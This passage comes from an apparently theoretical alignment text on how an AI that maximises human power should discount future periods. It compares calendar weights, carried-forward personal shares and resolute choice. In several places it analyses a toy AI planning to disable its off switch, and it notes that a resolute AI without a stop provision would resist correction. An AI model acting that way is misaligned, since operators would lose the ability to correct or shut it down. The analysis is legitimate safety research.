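Retraining or redeployment could turn calendar weights into weights that move with the present. This risk is derived from the theory, not from published findings about deployed systems. If developers restart the clock with each new version, the fuel plan survives a restart before date 7, but a restart after date 7 makes the AI use the fuel at date 10. If they restart it every period, the two kinds of weights are equivalent. Developers could avoid this by storing the weights as a table of actual years and passing the same table to each new version. They would also need to be able to correct errors in the table, and a correction can overturn plans just as an accidental restart can.

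Hyperbolic calendar weights also make the AI more patient as it ages. At date 0, the next period counts half as much as the current one. At date 50, it counts 51/52 as much, or about 0.98. This changes the result in the switch model where the AI's help could last 1,000 periods. There, the naive planner with hyperbolic weights never carries out its plan to disable the off switch in the next period. With calendar weights, the AI does carry it out, so making a plan stable is an improvement only if the plan is good.

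Calendar weights that stop at a fixed end date require the designer to know the AI's lifetime in advance, as Lattimore and Hutter note. Near the end date, the AI would also stop giving up some of people's current power to increase their later power. The upgrade that halves people's attainable goals for one period and doubles them afterwards is worthwhile only if more than two of the later periods count. The AI would therefore never make the upgrade in the last three periods before the cutoff, even if people would benefit from it for decades.

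### Carrying personal weights forward

The shifting shares of influence that Millner and Heal derived for groups of consumers also work for a sum of personal power scores. When the AI plans one period ahead, it discounts each person's scores from that period onward by an extra factor γ_i. When that period arrives, those scores are one period closer and the extra factor disappears. To rank the remaining plans as before, the AI has to multiply each person's share by γ_i.

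With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the second person's share of the total weight falls from one half to 0.3% after ten periods. The AI would then accept a one-unit loss in the second person's power score to gain about 0.003 units for the first person. Millner and Heal prove that if people's factors differ, non-dictatorial weighted sums of this kind can be time-consistent or time-invariant, but not both. They add that people's own choices cannot show which property the group should have, because a single person with exponential weights has both.

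Millner and Heal's main argument for carrying shares forward is a story about twins. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. They inherit a fortune, which a planner splits equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her half than Bertha has. A planner who resets the shares treats the sisters' claims as equal again and gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed her money. If the planner counts each sister's lifetime utility from the date of the inheritance, constant shares of it lead to the same decisions as the shares that shift over time.

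The argument depends on Ada having received her half early, and the human-power formula does not guarantee anything similar. Suppose an AI divides 60 units of fuel between two people over unlimited periods, and each person's power score rises with the logarithm of the fuel they get. The best plan gives each person fuel in proportion to their starting share times γ_i^t.

| | Starting shares | Fuel at date 0 | Fuel at date 3 | Total |
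|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, 0.9 | ½ | 5.0 | 3.6 | 50 |
| Second person, 0.5 | ½ | 5.0 | 0.6 | 10 |
| First person, 0.9 | ⅙ | 3.0 | 2.2 | 30 |
| Second person, 0.5 | ⅚ | 15.0 | 1.9 | 30 |

With equal starting shares, the second person gets as much fuel as the first at date 0 and less at every later date, so nothing makes up for their shrinking share. To reproduce the twins' equal split, the designer would have to give the second person five sixths of the starting weight. That person would then get more fuel than the first at dates 0 to 2 and less from date 3 onwards.

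Even the equal split may be unfair when the AI distributes power. Ada chose to spend her money, but the second person may never have agreed to have power early and little later. Someone who has spent an inheritance can also still vote, object or go to court, while someone the AI has left with few attainable goals may no longer be able to contest the arrangement. Carried-forward shares are easier to defend when people set their own factors and understand the consequences.

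There is some evidence that groups behave this way. Millner and Heal cite a study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues, which rejected a model with one discount factor for the whole household but found considerable support for one in which members' shares shift over time. This supports the idea as a description of families, which may have made their own bargains, but it is weaker evidence for how an AI should treat strangers.

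Later generations are also a difficulty because they are not present when the AI sets the first shares. Millner and Heal describe a nation that discovers a large oil deposit and must decide in each period how much to extract. They think the people alive in each period are likely to decide by their own views of the future, so a model with the same shares at every date may describe their behaviour better, even though it produces reversals. To judge what the nation ought to do, they describe a welfare function that discounts each citizen's utility from their birth, which is time-consistent because birth dates are fixed.

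An AI could likewise discount each person's power starting at their birth. Someone born at date 40 would then start with full weight instead of a weight that had been shrinking since the AI's launch, so the launch date would have no special status. But older people would count for less than younger ones on any given day. With a yearly factor of 0.99, a 60-year-old's power would count 0.55 times as much as a newborn's, and with 0.9 it would count 0.002 times as much.

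### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent follows the plan it adopted even if another option later looks better, and it does so without removing options or arranging a penalty beforehand. The AI with the fuel reserve would plan at period 0 to wait for the gain of 13 units in period 4. In period 3, with β = ½, using the fuel is worth 8 and waiting is worth 6.5, but the resolute AI still waits.

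Strotz stated the main objection in 1955. He thought it irrational to follow a plan just because it was once the best one, if it no longer is. In period 3, the reserve exists, both options are open and the AI's objective favours using the fuel. Its earlier intention to do something else gives nobody any power. A resolute AI therefore seems to ignore its current reasons in favour of reasons it used to have.

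McClennen replies on pragmatic grounds that an agent that can keep to its plans does better than one that cannot, and does not have to spend resources on a device to bind itself. In the fuel example, the sophisticated planner gains only 3 units, in period 1. The resolute AI's outcome is better by the standards of every period. In period 1, it counts as 6.5 units instead of 3. From period 2 onwards, the resolute AI still has 13 units to gain, while the sophisticated planner has none. If the AI were disposed to follow its period-3 reasons, it would have no fuel left by period 3.

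Shefrin reports a similar general result for consumption under hyperbolic weights, where some other plan is better than the sophisticated planner's by the standards of every date. But the reply does not cover every case. In the handover example, a resolute AI hands over in period 1, and people lose 3 units instead of the 5 they lose under a sophisticated planner. This is worse by the standards of period 1, when the immediate loss of 3 counts in full and the later loss of 5 counts as only 2.5. The AI therefore has to put its earlier evaluation above its present one.

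A defender of Strotz's objection can also accept that resoluteness is useful but deny that keeping to the plan is rational in period 3. By then the agent has already secured the benefit of having been resolute, and only has to choose between 8 units now and 13 units later. The disagreement is about whether to assess an agent's choices one at a time or the rule that produces all of them.

That disagreement matters less for a designer than for a person, because the designer chooses the rule before the AI faces any of the choices. As long as the AI's world model is correct, following the best plan from period 0 leads to the same actions as keeping the weights from period 0. A resolute AI therefore behaves like one with calendar weights and has the same problem with its start date. If it adopted its plan in period 1 of the handover instead of period 0, it would stick to that plan and hand over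 in period 2.

If the world model turns out to be wrong, an AI with calendar weights can recompute its plan using the same weights, but a resolute AI needs a further rule for when a plan lapses. If the rule is too strict, the AI keeps waiting to use its fuel even after a closed road has removed the reason to wait. If it is too loose, the AI can choose afresh after any small surprise, and its shifting weights again determine the plan.

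The plan also has to allow people to change it. A policy can include stopping when the operators say so, so that an AI that stops is still following its plan. Without such a provision, a resolute AI would resist correction in the same way it resists other temptations to abandon the plan.
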